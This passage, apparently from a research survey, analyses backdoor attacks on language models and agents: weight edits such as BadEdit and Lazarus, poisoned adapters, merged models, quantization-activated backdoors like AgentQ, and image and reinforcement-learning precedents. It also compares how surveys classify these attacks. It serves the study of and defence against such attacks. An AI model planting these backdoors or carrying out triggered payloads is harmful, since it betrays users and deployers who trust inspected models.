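To change the fact, an editor replaces W with W + Δ, choosing Δ so that the same key gives a new value. Other keys should keep their old values.

Suppose each key has only two numbers. The output is the first number times the first column of W, plus the second number times the second column. If the trigger's key is (0, 1) and an ordinary phrase has the key (1, 0), the attacker can rewrite the second column without affecting the ordinary phrase. But the output for a phrase with the key (0.8, 0.6) would change 60% as much as the trigger's. The attacker therefore needs an edit that barely changes the output for ordinary text. To find one, the attacker estimates from sample text which keys the model normally uses.

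A backdoor is harder to insert than a fact because the trigger has to work in any sentence, and its key varies with the surrounding words. Li and colleagues therefore added a rare made-up word to each of 15 short examples of the target task and took a key from each one. For every key, they searched for the value most likely to produce the attacker's output. They also used the clean versions of the examples to protect the model's normal performance on the task. They applied the edits in batches because editing with all the examples at once worked less well.

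The edit took 120 seconds on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 380 seconds on GPT-J (6 billion). It changed about 2% of the weights in GPT-2 XL and 3% in GPT-J. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), apparently measured with one output per input, before and after further training on clean data. The clean data was the task's whole training set for the two classification tasks and the Alpaca instruction dataset for the other two.

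| Payload | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Film review labelled "negative" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 89.3% |
| News story labelled "sports" | 99.95% → 99.9% | 100% → 85.1% |
| A false fact about someone's mother tongue | 99.8% → 99.9% | 99.97% → 99.9% |
| Negative opinion on any topic | 96.4% → 82.5% | 96.9% → 84.4% |

Conventional poisoned fine-tuning needed far more data to compete with BadEdit. With the same 15 examples, it reached an ASR of 73.7% for film reviews on GPT-2 XL, and later fine-tuning on clean data cut that to 22.2%. With all 67,349 training examples, half of them poisoned, it reached about 99%, but it took more than two hours and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5 to 31.6. After BadEdit, the score was 44.3.

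BadEdit also leaves no poisoned dataset for a defender to inspect. But the evidence for its reliability comes from two old models. One of them, GPT-2 XL, classified only 57.8% of film reviews correctly without examples in the prompt, even before the edit. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, such edits worked much less well on recent models.

### Lazarus: a few unused neurons

A newer attack, Lazarus, works on recent models and changes far fewer weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research and four co-authors described it in November 2026. They credit the central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it while running largely on its own.

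Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward network has input weights that determine when it becomes active and output weights that determine what it contributes. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them would barely change the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons in the model's last feed-forward network so that they became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons fire one after another, each forcing one token of the payload, so a short command needs about as many neurons as it has tokens. If that command downloads and runs a program, the attacker can do anything the agent has permission to do.

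TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent repaired a server normally for three turns. An error message from the server then triggered the download.

The table gives the share of triggered test runs in which the payload appeared.

| Model | Neurons edited | ASR, edit fitted on 23 runs | ASR, edit fitted on about 2,400 runs |
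|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 51.0% | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in the benign test runs. The paper's abstract calls the Qwen model "equally vulnerable", which these figures don't support. The backdoor was also weaker in an agent format that the researchers had not used to fit the edit. In that format, the model produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

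The attacker needs write access to the weights. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security. Papailiopoulos told the publication that AI agents can spot such edits, but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He said reliable detection requires comparing the file with the original weights.

Without the original weights for comparison, a detector built by an AI agent found 91.4% of the edited test models but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. On a site with 10,000 models, one of them backdoored, it would raise about 970 false alarms. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026), Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, argues that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed an edit to evade it.

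### Adapters, merged models and compressed copies

Comparing a model with the original is simplest when the two files should be identical. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so a defender has to look for suspicious differences among many legitimate ones. Lazarus should still stand out because it changes a few groups of weights by a large amount, but a backdoor that training spreads across the weights may not. Three common ways of reusing models also give attackers new entry points.

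**Shared adapters.** An attacker can publish a backdoored low-rank adapter (a small add-on file of weight changes) without publishing a model, and a user who checks only the original model will find nothing wrong. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) reports that earlier work showed a poisoned adapter could break a language model's safety training once users merged it into the model. Before merging, the user can remove the backdoor by removing the adapter. After merging, the backdoor is part of the model's weights, and the user needs a clean copy of the model or a record of what the adapter changed to remove it.

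**Merged models.** Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model without further training. If θ is the pretrained weights and θ_i the weights of version i, a common method computes θ + Σ λ_i(θ_i − θ), where λ_i scales the changes made in version i. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that existing backdoors had an ASR below 20% when λ_i was 0.3, which shrinks the attacker's changes to 30% of their original size. They designed a trigger and a training method that work whether λ_i is small or large, which raised the ASR above 90%. The attacker contributes only one model but can target a task that another contributor's model provides. For example, a backdoored classifier of everyday objects can make the merged model read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how well the attack works on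 text generation.

**Compressed copies.** An attacker can publish a model that behaves normally until a user compresses it by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. The attacker first trains a backdoored model, then retrains it to behave normally while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value. For example, if the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1 and the backdoor needs a certain weight to be 0.1, retraining can move that weight anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. Quantization then rounds the weights back to the values the backdoor needs, and the backdoor returns.

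#### AgentQ: an agent that changes when compressed

Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on text generation in 2024. When Liu and Yan applied the same method to agents, the compressed models lost much of their ability to use tools. They made about five tool calls where one was needed, so the surrounding software would probably reject the output before running the payload. AgentQ limits this loss by planting the backdoor only in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. It also keeps the weights within ranges that work for three compressed formats at once.

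The experiments covered six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three payloads: a call to the attacker's chosen tool, unwanted text inside an otherwise correct call, and a recommendation for a particular travel company. At full precision, the attack success rate was zero in all 18 combinations of model and payload. After compression it was between 76% and 100%, apparently measured with one response per input. These figures are for whichever of the three formats gave the highest rate in each combination, so a user of any one format might face a lower risk. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the attacked model kept at least 90% of the original's score on ordinary tasks.

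In a further test on the largest model, Liu and Yan put the trigger in a tool's reply instead of the user's input. The compressed agent produced the payload in all 30 attempts, while the full-precision agent never did.

The attack's success depends on how the quantization method rounds weights. In a small experiment, the attack success rate was 87% with AWQ, which rounds each weight separately, but 0% with GPTQ, which adjusts later weights to make up for earlier rounding errors. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) calculate the smallest change in weights that can produce a given change in output, and use it to derive compression thresholds for such attacks.

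Liu and Yan recommend testing a model at full precision and in every compressed format, then investigating any difference in behaviour. Inspecting the weights helped little, because their statistics nearly matched a clean model's. Comparing behaviour has the usual limitation that the test inputs must contain the trigger, since the compressed agents never called the attacker's tool without it.

Compression changes the model rather than the input, so it is not itself a trigger. A victim who compresses the model unknowingly completes the backdoor, just as retraining by the victim completed the latent backdoor in face recognition. Insertion happens when the attacker prepares the published file, and activation happens when someone uses the compressed agent. A scheme that records only those two stages would miss the compression step between them, after which a defender could test the compressed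 file before using it.

### Which attacks depend on large models?

BadEdit and Lazarus continue the older practice of publishing a model with poisoned weights, as Kurita and colleagues did in 2020. So do the poisoned coding-agent checkpoints that Minnich and colleagues discuss. Editing replaces training as the attacker's method, but the victim still downloads a complete, backdoored model. Gao and colleagues had already included tampering with a finished model's weights among their six attack surfaces.

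Adapter attacks depend more on large models, because low-rank adapters became popular as a way to avoid the expense of retraining them. Merging relies on many people fine-tuning the same pretrained model. This is common with large language models, but it also happens with the image models that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

Quantization attacks are harder to classify. Researchers have also carried them out on vision models, so the method does not require a language model. Large models create more opportunities for these attacks, because many users can run these models on their own computers only after compression.

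## The same attacks under different classification schemes

BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by changing a few weights in a trained model, appears in a different category in each of four surveys. Zhou and colleagues put it under pretraining, Zhao and colleagues under full-parameter fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues under inference-time threats, and Xu and Parhi under training-phase attacks.

The table below compares how the four surveys file eleven attacks. Three of the attacks need a short introduction:

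- **TA2**, by Wang and Shu (2023), changes a model's internal activity without training it. The attacker measures how the activity behind an unaligned model's answers differs from that behind clean ones. Adding this difference at a chosen layer pushes the target model towards harmful answers.
- **TrojLLM**, by Xue and colleagues (2024), searches for a prompt and a trigger that work together on a model the attacker can only query.
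- **GCG** (greedy coordinate gradient), by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), searches for a string of tokens that gets an ordinary, unaltered model to answer a harmful request.

The last three columns give the actual insertion stage, storage location and activation stage. "Use" means when someone uses the finished system. A dash means the survey does not classify the attack as a backdoor.

| Attack | Zhou and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Xu and Parhi | Insertion | Storage | Activation |
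|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Inference | Full-parameter | Inference-time | Training (input-based) | Adding documents to the store | Document store | Retrieval, then the answer |
| BadEdit | Pretraining | Full-parameter | Inference-time | Training (weight-based) | Editing a finished model | Model weights | Use |
| TA2 | Pretraining | No fine-tuning | Inference-time | Training (weight-based) | Altering a finished model | Vectors added inside the model | Use |
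| TrojLLM | Inference | Parameter-efficient | – | Training (input-based) | Writing the prompt | Prompt | Use |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Inference | Full-parameter | Inference-time | – | Fine-tuning | Model weights | Use |
| Long and colleagues | Inference | – | Inference-time | – | Training the retriever; adding documents | Retriever weights and document store | Retrieval |
| GCG | Pretraining | – | – | – | Nothing planted | Nothing stored | Use |
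| BadChain | Inference | No fine-tuning | Training-time | Training (reasoning-based) | Writing the prompt | Prompt | Use |
| ICLAttack | Inference | No fine-tuning | Inference-time | Training (reasoning-based) | Writing the prompt | Prompt | Use |
| Virtual prompt injection | Fine-tuning | Parameter-efficient | Training-time | Training (input-based) | Instruction data | Model weights | Use |
| RankPoison | Fine-tuning | Full-parameter | Training-time | Training (input-based) | Preference data | Reward model, then model weights | Use |

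Some of these labels differ but are compatible. Zhou and colleagues classify attacks by phase and Zhao and colleagues by the amount of retraining, so BadChain can be both "inference" and "no fine-tuning". But "inference" conflicts with "full-parameter fine-tuning", because Zhou and colleagues describe a model's parameters as fixed at inference. The two surveys therefore contradict each other on PoisonedRAG, TrojLLM and the attack by Kandpal and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues have the better label for PoisonedRAG, and Zhao and colleagues have the better one for Kandpal's attack.

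### Insertion or activation

Kandpal and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a model, and it activates when a user gives the model a prompt with solved examples. Two surveys classify the attack by when the backdoor activates. Zhou and colleagues place it under inference, though they state that the attacker inserts it through fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues include it among inference-time attacks, even though they define those as attacks that exploit clean models and this one needs a backdoored model.

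Neither survey applies this rule to other attacks. Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection, which ties a hidden instruction to a topic, also activates only when a user raises that topic, but both surveys classify it under training. If they classified all attacks by when they activate, every attack in the table would fall under inference. Sorting attacks by activation is useful only with narrower categories, such as retrieval, a reasoning step or a tool's reply.

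The gap between insertion and activation is especially wide in the attack by Hu and colleagues, which plants an agent's harmful command through web text. The attacker acts during pretraining, partly because the researchers believe later training data is usually private and curated. The payload causes harm only after the developer has turned the model into an agent. A reader could reasonably look for this attack under either "pretraining" or "agents".

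### The model attacked or the component altered

Zhao and colleagues discuss PoisonedRAG in their section on full-parameter fine-tuning, although the attack involves no fine-tuning. They correctly describe it as adding a few poisoned texts to a knowledge database.

TrojLLM is a harder case because it does involve training, though not of the model under attack. Let f be the target model's output, P the prompt, T the trigger, x an input, y its correct label and y* the attacker's label. The attacker looks for the P and T that maximise

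Σ R(f(P, x), y) + Σ R(f(P, T, x), y*)

where R rewards the model for giving the stated label. The first sum keeps the prompt accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second makes the trigger work. As Xu and Parhi explain, the attacker first finds an accurate prompt, then holds it fixed while searching for a trigger, and finally extends the prompt until both results are good enough. Reinforcement learning trains a separate generator that proposes the tokens. The target model's weights never change.

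Zhao and colleagues classify TrojLLM under prompt-tuning, a parameter-efficient method, while Zhou and colleagues classify it under inference. Both labels are defensible, but the first describes how the attacker prepares the prompt and the second describes the state of the model that processes it.

The same ambiguity affects the retriever that Long and colleagues backdoored with grammatical errors. The label "inference" fits the language model, which is unchanged, but not the retriever, which the attacker has trained on poisoned data. When a system has several parts, a stage label needs to specify which part it describes.

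### Catch-all categories

Surveys sometimes put an attack in a category only because no other category fits it better. Zhao and colleagues discuss PoisonedRAG, agent backdoors and BadEdit together under "Other" in their full-parameter section. The full-parameter label is misleading for BadEdit, which they describe as changing only a small number of parameters.

Xu and Parhi place every backdoor in the training phase. They define their input-based group as attacks that modify the training dataset and require full access to it. They include TrojLLM in this group, although they describe it as working without access to the model's internal parameters.

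Zhou and colleagues define several groups by something other than phase. One group, listed under pretraining, contains attacks in which a GPT model helped write the poison. Another contains attacks on models that write code and is listed under fine-tuning, even though it includes an attack that poisons pretraining. Zhou and colleagues list W2SAttack, in which a small backdoored model passes its backdoor to a larger one, under both phases and acknowledge the overlap.

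The survey also covers more than its stated scope of white-box attacks at training time, as noted in its introduction. Its summary table lists 31 attacks, and only 11 have "white-box" as their sole access level. Of the six inference attacks, five are black-box and one is gray-box, meaning the attacker has partial access. Including these attacks makes the survey more useful, but a reader relying on the stated scope would not expect them.

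### Plain errors

Liu and colleagues classify BadChain under supervised fine-tuning and describe it as inserting a malicious reasoning step during training. But BadChain involves no training, because the attacker puts the malicious step in the prompt's worked examples. The other surveys also describe it as involving no training, although Xu and Parhi put it in a category that doesn't fit that description.

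The retriever attack by Long and colleagues and *TrojanRAG* both plant documents in the knowledge base for the backdoored retriever to find. Liu and colleagues also mistakenly write that these attacks work without touching the knowledge base, which could lead a defender to conclude that checking the documents is useless.

In their overview table, Zhao and colleagues list PoisonedRAG's trigger as "grammatical", but PoisonedRAG has no such trigger. The description fits the attack by Long and colleagues, so the two entries may have been mixed up.

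The text and the summary table in the survey by Zhou and colleagues disagree about at least four attacks:

| Attack | Phase in the text | Phase in the table |
|---|---|---|
| CBA, which needs several triggers at once | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| SynGhost, which uses syntax as the trigger | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| ALANCA, which misleads models that read code | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| CodeBreaker, which makes a model suggest insecure code | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |

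Anyone who counts attacks per phase will therefore get different totals from the same survey.

Listing GCG as a pretraining attack is a different kind of mistake, because GCG isn't a backdoor attack. The attacker uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tests them by running the model and keeps the best. The attacker doesn't change the model, so the result is an adversarial example. Zhou and colleagues include GCG in a section on optimising triggers and note that such methods are useful in every phase. They cite an instruction-tuning attack that uses gradients to choose its trigger, which is a good reason for a survey of backdoor attacks to explain the technique.

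### Does a three-part record settle the disagreements?

Recording a backdoor's insertion, storage and activation separately resolves the surveys' conflicts about timing. Kandpal's backdoor enters during fine-tuning, stays in the weights and activates when the model is used, and no survey's description contradicts this. The four categories that surveys assign to BadEdit also reduce to one record, in which the attacker edits a finished model and the backdoor stays in the weights and activates when someone uses the model.

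The record also helps with systems with several components, provided that it names each component. In Long and colleagues' attack, the retriever and the planted documents each need one entry for insertion and one for storage.

Sorting backdoors by storage location only partly solves the problem of attacks that fit no category. If the categories are weights, prompts, document stores, agent memory and tools, they exclude two attacks that Zhou and colleagues describe. One adds modules to the model's architecture that detect trigger tokens and disturb the layers with random noise. The other, TFLexAttack, alters the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Zhou and colleagues classify TFLexAttack as "knowledge poisoning", along with attacks on document stores. Both attacks, like the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues studied, would fit an additional category for the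 code and files that come with a model's weights.

This format makes some misreadings of a paper easier to spot, though no format can prevent them. Anyone who entered "training" as BadChain's insertion stage would have to name the poisoned training data, and BadChain doesn't poison any. The first two entries for GCG would be blank, which suggests that it does not belong in the table.

However, an attack can fill all three entries in the record without being a backdoor. PoisonedRAG fills them, but it is closer to targeted misinformation. TA2 also fills them, but Zhou and colleagues list no trigger for it. If the added vectors affect every answer, TA2 is not a backdoor as defined here either. A fourth entry for the trigger would make both problems visible.

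Classifying attacks by lifecycle stage also loses some useful information. TrojLLM, BadChain and ICLAttack have identical records because in each case the attacker writes a prompt that later activates. But someone can write BadChain's false reasoning step by hand, whereas TrojLLM requires a long automated search with many queries to the target. Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by the resources they need, which separates TrojLLM from the other two.

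### An attack that needs two records

Li and colleagues describe a route they call environment-mediated poisoning. Developers often train agents on records of earlier runs, and an attacker can tamper with the material those runs come from. The harmful behaviour then enters the training data through the normal collection process.

Suppose a company sends an agent to browse shopping sites and saves its runs as training examples. An attacker has written a page that makes the agent take a harmful action whenever a certain brand appears. A new agent trained on these runs learns to take the same action when it sees the brand, even on sites the attacker has never touched.

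| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Writing the web page | Training on the saved runs |
| Storage | Web page | Model weights |
| Activation | While the company collects runs | When a customer uses the new agent |

The attacker acted only once, but each column reasonably describes the attack. Li and colleagues classify this route under fine-tuning, where the lasting backdoor forms. A defender who saw only that label might check the dataset's outside contributors, but this example has none because the company made the dataset itself. A record that listed only the web page would leave out the backdoor that remains after the page is gone.

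Poisoned pretraining text also travels from a web page through a dataset into a model, but no agent acts on the page before training, so one record is enough. Environment-mediated poisoning needs two linked records because the first activation produces the material for the second insertion.

Attacks on chatbots that learn from their users are also hard to assign to a single stage. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment by Weeks and colleagues (2023) in which users were abusive towards a deployed chatbot, and an update based on its conversations made it toxic. Users supplied the harmful conversations while one version was deployed, and training the next version on them made the effect permanent. Fendley and colleagues avoid choosing a stage by discussing the experiment under "unique tasks". Their account mentions no trigger, so this was not a backdoor, but a backdoor could be introduced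 in the same way.

The storage location can also change within a single task. In the *BackdoorAgent* experiments, triggers planted in one component spread through an agent's intermediate results. A full record would have to list every copy, which soon becomes impractical.

### The case for a single axis

Classifying attacks along one axis gives each attack one main place in a survey, which helps readers find it. Combining the seven entry points considered here with five storage locations would give 35 categories, most of them empty, and adding activation as a third axis would create even more.

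Stages are also a natural choice because they correspond to points when a defender can act. Liu and colleagues divide defences into the same two groups as attacks, training-time and inference-time. Li and colleagues found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, which gives some experimental support for classifying by stage.

Defences don't always counter the attacks listed under the same heading, because a defence's stage is the point at which the defender acts, which may be long after the attacker did. One of the inference-time defences that Liu and colleagues describe adds clean solved examples to the prompt to counteract a backdoor planted in training. Zhou and colleagues point out that ONION, the filter that deletes out-of-place words, can clean training data as well as users' inputs.

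Defenders therefore need attacks sorted in different ways. Someone who assembles training data needs them sorted by insertion stage, because that shows which contributors to check. A company that downloads a finished model can no longer influence its training, so a list sorted by storage location or activation stage would be more useful. A survey with a single axis can serve either of them well if it names the axis and applies it to every attack.

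Most of the conflicts in the first table arise because surveys switch classification axes partway through, not because they use only one. Even an explicit rule can be hard to follow. Fendley and colleagues exclude attacks on already-trained models, yet they cite BadEdit, which edits a trained model's weights, among the poisoning attacks that survive further fine-tuning.

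## Which stages have a counterpart in image classification

Some backdoor attacks on language models repeat older attacks on image models, while others depend on parts that image classifiers never had. Comparing each attack with earlier image work on three points helps to tell them apart:

- **Altered object:** whether both attackers change the same kind of thing, such as training examples, finished weights or stored documents.
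- **Storage location:** whether the backdoor waits in the same place until activation.
- **Trigger:** whether the trigger reaches the model in the same way, for instance inside the user's input.

A stage counts as carried over if an earlier image attack matches it on all three points, and as partly carried over if the match covers only some of the attacks at that stage.

Which stages have a counterpart depends on how broadly one reads "the same kind". Nothing matches if words and pixels count as different kinds, and treating all training data as one kind would equate a false human ranking with a mislabelled stop sign. This comparison matches items by role, so a web page matches a captioned web photograph because a crawler collects both as raw training material. It ignores the payload because a classifier can only output a label, so comparing payloads would rule out almost every attack that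 makes a model write or act.

### Pretraining: two candidates that match different attacks

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) attacks CLIP, an OpenAI design that learns from captioned images on the web. One encoder, f, turns an image a into a vector, and another, g, does the same for a caption b. Training raises f(a) · g(b) when the image and caption belong together and lowers it when they don't. The trained model can label an image by comparing the image's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog".

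The attacker adds images that carry a small patch and pairs them with captions about the target, such as basketball. Training can fit such a pair by moving the image's vector or the caption's, but only moving the image's vector creates the intended backdoor. The attacker uses many different captions because changing how the model encodes one patch is easier than changing how it encodes all the captions.

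Poisoning 300 of three million images (0.01%) gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%. The attack alters web data, stores the backdoor in the weights and uses a trigger in the input, so it matches the attack on web text that Zhang, Rando and colleagues published three years later.

Some questions later studied in text models also arose with image models. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work when they used the model directly but fail after they trained a simple classifier on its vectors, and they did not settle why. In a related attack without a trigger, three poisoned examples among three million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. The attack did worse on the larger dataset even with five times as many poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number needed stayed nearly constant for text. However, the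 two image datasets also differed in content.

In the other candidate, by Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, the attacker takes a finished image encoder and retrains it. The attacker needs a set of unlabelled images and at least one reference photograph r of the target class. If f is the clean encoder, f′ the backdoored one, x ⊕ e an image with the trigger and s the similarity of two vectors, the attacker minimises the average over the images x of

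−s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) − λ₁ s(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂ s(f′(x), f(x))

The first term trains the encoder to produce similar feature vectors for triggered images and the reference photograph. The second keeps the photograph's feature vector close to the one the clean encoder produced, and the third preserves the encoder's behaviour on ordinary images. Classifiers that other people build on the encoder then inherit the backdoor. Across six combinations of datasets, the ASR was between 95.0% and 99.7%, with one attempt per image. In one combination, dropping the second term cut the ASR from 99.7% to 59.2%. Dropping the third cut it to 9.1%, because the classifier became less accurate and misclassified the reference photograph.

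*BadEncoder* attacks a pretrained model but not its pretraining data, so it corresponds to publishing a backdoored model. Kurita and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of attack on text models in 2020. Similar attacks on image classifiers came earlier, with one in *BadNets* in 2017 and the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues in 2019. According to *BadEncoder*, the latent backdoor would need many labelled images from the victim's task, which its own attack does not.

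### Instruction data and finished weights

The 2017 attack by Chen, Liu and colleagues on face recognition is a clear counterpart to poisoning instruction data. It used glasses as the trigger, much as Wan and colleagues used a fixed phrase.

Topic triggers match image attacks less closely, because nobody adds the topic to the input. The nearest image attack is Clean Image Backdoor, which targets classifiers that give a photograph several labels. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) describes an attacker who adds "cat" to the labels of a photograph of a dog and people without changing the picture. The ordinary content of a photograph can then act as the trigger.

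Editing finished weights also has a counterpart in image classification. Gao, Doan and colleagues listed bit flips in 2020, and *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites TBT, a targeted bit-flip attack from 2020. BadEdit and Lazarus choose which weights to change in new ways, but they too alter finished weights.

### Retrieval: the retriever, but not the store

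Image search had a backdoored retriever well before Long and colleagues attacked text search in 2024. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning*, attacked deep hashing, in which a model turns each image into a short code of 1s and −1s. The search engine returns the images whose codes differ least from the query's. *BadHash* (2022), a later attack on the same kind of system, gives the distance between two codes of length K as

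d = (K − c_q · c_i) / 2

which is the number of positions where they differ. Suppose a shop's kettles have the code (1, 1, −1, −1) and its toasters (−1, 1, 1, −1). A customer's photograph of a kettle gets the kettle code, so kettles are at distance 0 and toasters at distance 2. If the trigger changes the photograph's code to (−1, 1, 1, −1), the distances swap and the shop shows toasters.

The attacker puts the trigger on training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. As with image classifiers, the model then has little reason to learn the trigger. Distorting the images in the usual way moves their codes far from the originals but may leave them close to one another, so the model can still find a common code without using the trigger. Gao, Bai and colleagues therefore chose distortions that maximise

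λ × (average distance between the distorted images) + (1 − λ) × (average distance from the originals)

They set λ to 0.8, which puts most of the weight on scattering the images.

They poisoned 60 of about 10,000 training images and scored the results by how high target-class images ranked, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 64-bit codes, the score rose from 20.4 to 77.7 on ImageNet, from 18.0 to 93.2 on a scene dataset, and from 12.0 to 59.0 on a dataset of everyday photographs. Search quality for ordinary queries barely changed. These are ranking scores, so they can't be compared directly with an ASR.

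The attacker alters the retriever's training data, the backdoor is stored in the retriever's weights, and the trigger is in the query. Long and colleagues' attack shares these three features but also requires planted passages. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) is a closer match because the victim's documents are all genuine.

Poisoning a document store differs from these attacks on image search. The attacker in the 2021 study works through the training data and leaves the image database alone, and *BadHash* also works through training data. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* makes an unaltered photograph retrieve a malicious image, but it too poisons the training data, and it appeared after PoisonedRAG and Phantom. Image search also returns its results to a person, so a planted image has no language model to steer.

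### Demonstrations: no room in a classifier

A conventional image classifier takes one picture and returns a label. Its input has no place for solved examples, so BadChain and ICLAttack, which rely on such examples, have no counterpart in conventional image classification.

Zhou and colleagues list Anydoor as an inference attack on multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. It alters the border, corner or pixels of the input image. Anydoor is not an earlier precedent from image classification, because its targets contain language models and it dates from February 2024, about the same time as BadChain and ICLAttack.

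Visual prompting is a closer counterpart to prompting with demonstrations. It adds a learned pattern of pixels to every picture so that an unchanged model performs a new task, and an attacker could supply a poisoned pattern. But someone has to train that pattern, whereas a poisoned demonstration needs no training. Visual prompting is therefore more comparable to prompt-tuning, which attackers of text models targeted early. The bibliography of Jin and colleagues includes BadPrompt, a 2022 attack on learned text prompts.

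### Agents: precedents from reinforcement learning

Unlike an image classifier, a game-playing agent acts and then observes the result. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. When the patch was present during training, the attacker set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise.

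Tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%, was enough for the attacks with a target action. The backdoored agents took that action at 99% to 100% of the steps where the trigger was present. In the game Breakout, backdoored agents that were continuously shown the trigger lost a life after 20 to 26 steps on average, compared with 723 for a clean agent. Without the trigger, they lasted about as long as the clean agent.

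This closely resembles the Observation-Attack that Yang, Bi and colleagues tested on language-model agents in 2024. In both, the attacker tampers with training runs, the backdoor stays in the weights, and the trigger appears in something the agent observes. The main difference is that the language model imitates poisoned example runs, while the game agent learns from false rewards. So an approach with no counterpart in image classification can still have a precedent elsewhere in machine learning.

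Persistence across steps also has a precedent. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a grid without falling into holes. The agent used an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. In one demonstration, the trigger appeared only at step 12, but from then on the agent headed for the attacker's destination instead of the user's.

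When the researchers changed some of the internal values by hand, the agent switched destinations and still avoided the holes. The backdoor also activated without any trigger on one empty grid larger than the training grid, and the agent went to the attacker's destination.

However, the grid agent's attacker trains the model and never writes directly to its internal state. The attack is therefore a precedent for the lasting effect, but not for poisoned memory records such as AgentPoison's. Neither the grid agent nor the Atari agents call external tools, so they have no counterpart to a malicious tool description.

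### Rewards, clicks and human rankings

*TrojDRL* also comes closest to poisoned preference data. Its weaker attacker can alter the agent's observations and rewards but not its actions, so the agent has to try the target action before the attacker can reward that action. Rando and Tramèr's attacker has a similar problem when the model nearly always refuses.

An Atari agent chooses among a few actions and will often try the target action by chance. This could help explain why *TrojDRL* needed to poison 0.025% of the training steps, while the other attack needed to poison about 5% of the rankings. The attacker in *TrojDRL* also sets the reward directly, without first having to corrupt a reward model.

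Deep hashing does train on pairs, but it learns whether two images are alike, not which is better. Recommender systems are a more promising place to look. Many learn that an item a user clicked should score higher than one the user ignored, with a loss of the form

−log σ( score of clicked item − score of ignored item )

which has the same form as the reward model's loss. An attacker with fake accounts can supply false clicks and so false preferences. Search engines that learn to rank pages from clicks are exposed in a similar way.

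Attackers usually use such fake clicks, though, to promote an item to everyone. Like Best-of-Venom, this is poisoning without a trigger, so it is not a backdoor. An attack that promoted the item only to users with some unusual viewing history would have a trigger, and an example from before 2023 would be a precedent.

### The verdicts

| Stage | Closest earlier attack on images | Verdict | Precedent elsewhere |
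|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Carlini and Terzis: captioned web images | Carried over | – |
| Instruction data | Chen and colleagues: added face photographs | Carried over | – |
| Preference data | – | No counterpart found | Kiourti and colleagues: false rewards. Recommender systems: false preferences, without a trigger |
| Demonstrations | – | No counterpart found | – |
| Retrieval | Gao, Bai and colleagues: backdoored image search | Partly carried over (the retriever, not the document store) | – |
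| Agent observations | – | No counterpart found | Kiourti and colleagues: a patch on a game screen |
| Agent memory | – | No counterpart found | Yang, Iyer and colleagues: an effect that outlasts the trigger, but no poisoned records |
| Tools | – | No counterpart found | – |
| Finished weights | *BadNets*, latent backdoors, bit flips | Carried over | – |

Wherever a stage has a counterpart in image classification, the backdoor is in a model's weights. It is fairly certain that attacks through demonstrations and tools have no counterpart in ordinary classifiers, which lack these components. The same conclusion is less certain for preference data and document stores, because a single overlooked paper on ranking or image search could change it.

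A stage can have a counterpart in image classification and still lack a working defence. Jia and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that pushes inputs towards one label, and MNTD, a trained backdoor detector. Neither detected the backdoor in classifiers built on their encoder. In *TrojDRL*, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the trigger when the payload was one fixed action, but failed when the payload was random actions. A defence that expects one fixed output may have the same difficulty with language models, whose payloads can also take many forms.

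### Two surveys that compare old and new

Two surveys from 2025 compare backdoors in language models with those in earlier neural networks. A comparison like the one in *Backdoor threats in large language models* works well for poisoned training data and published models, because a reader who understands *BadNets* already understands much of the attack. It could mislead a reader about a poisoned prompt or memory record, since neither changes the model.

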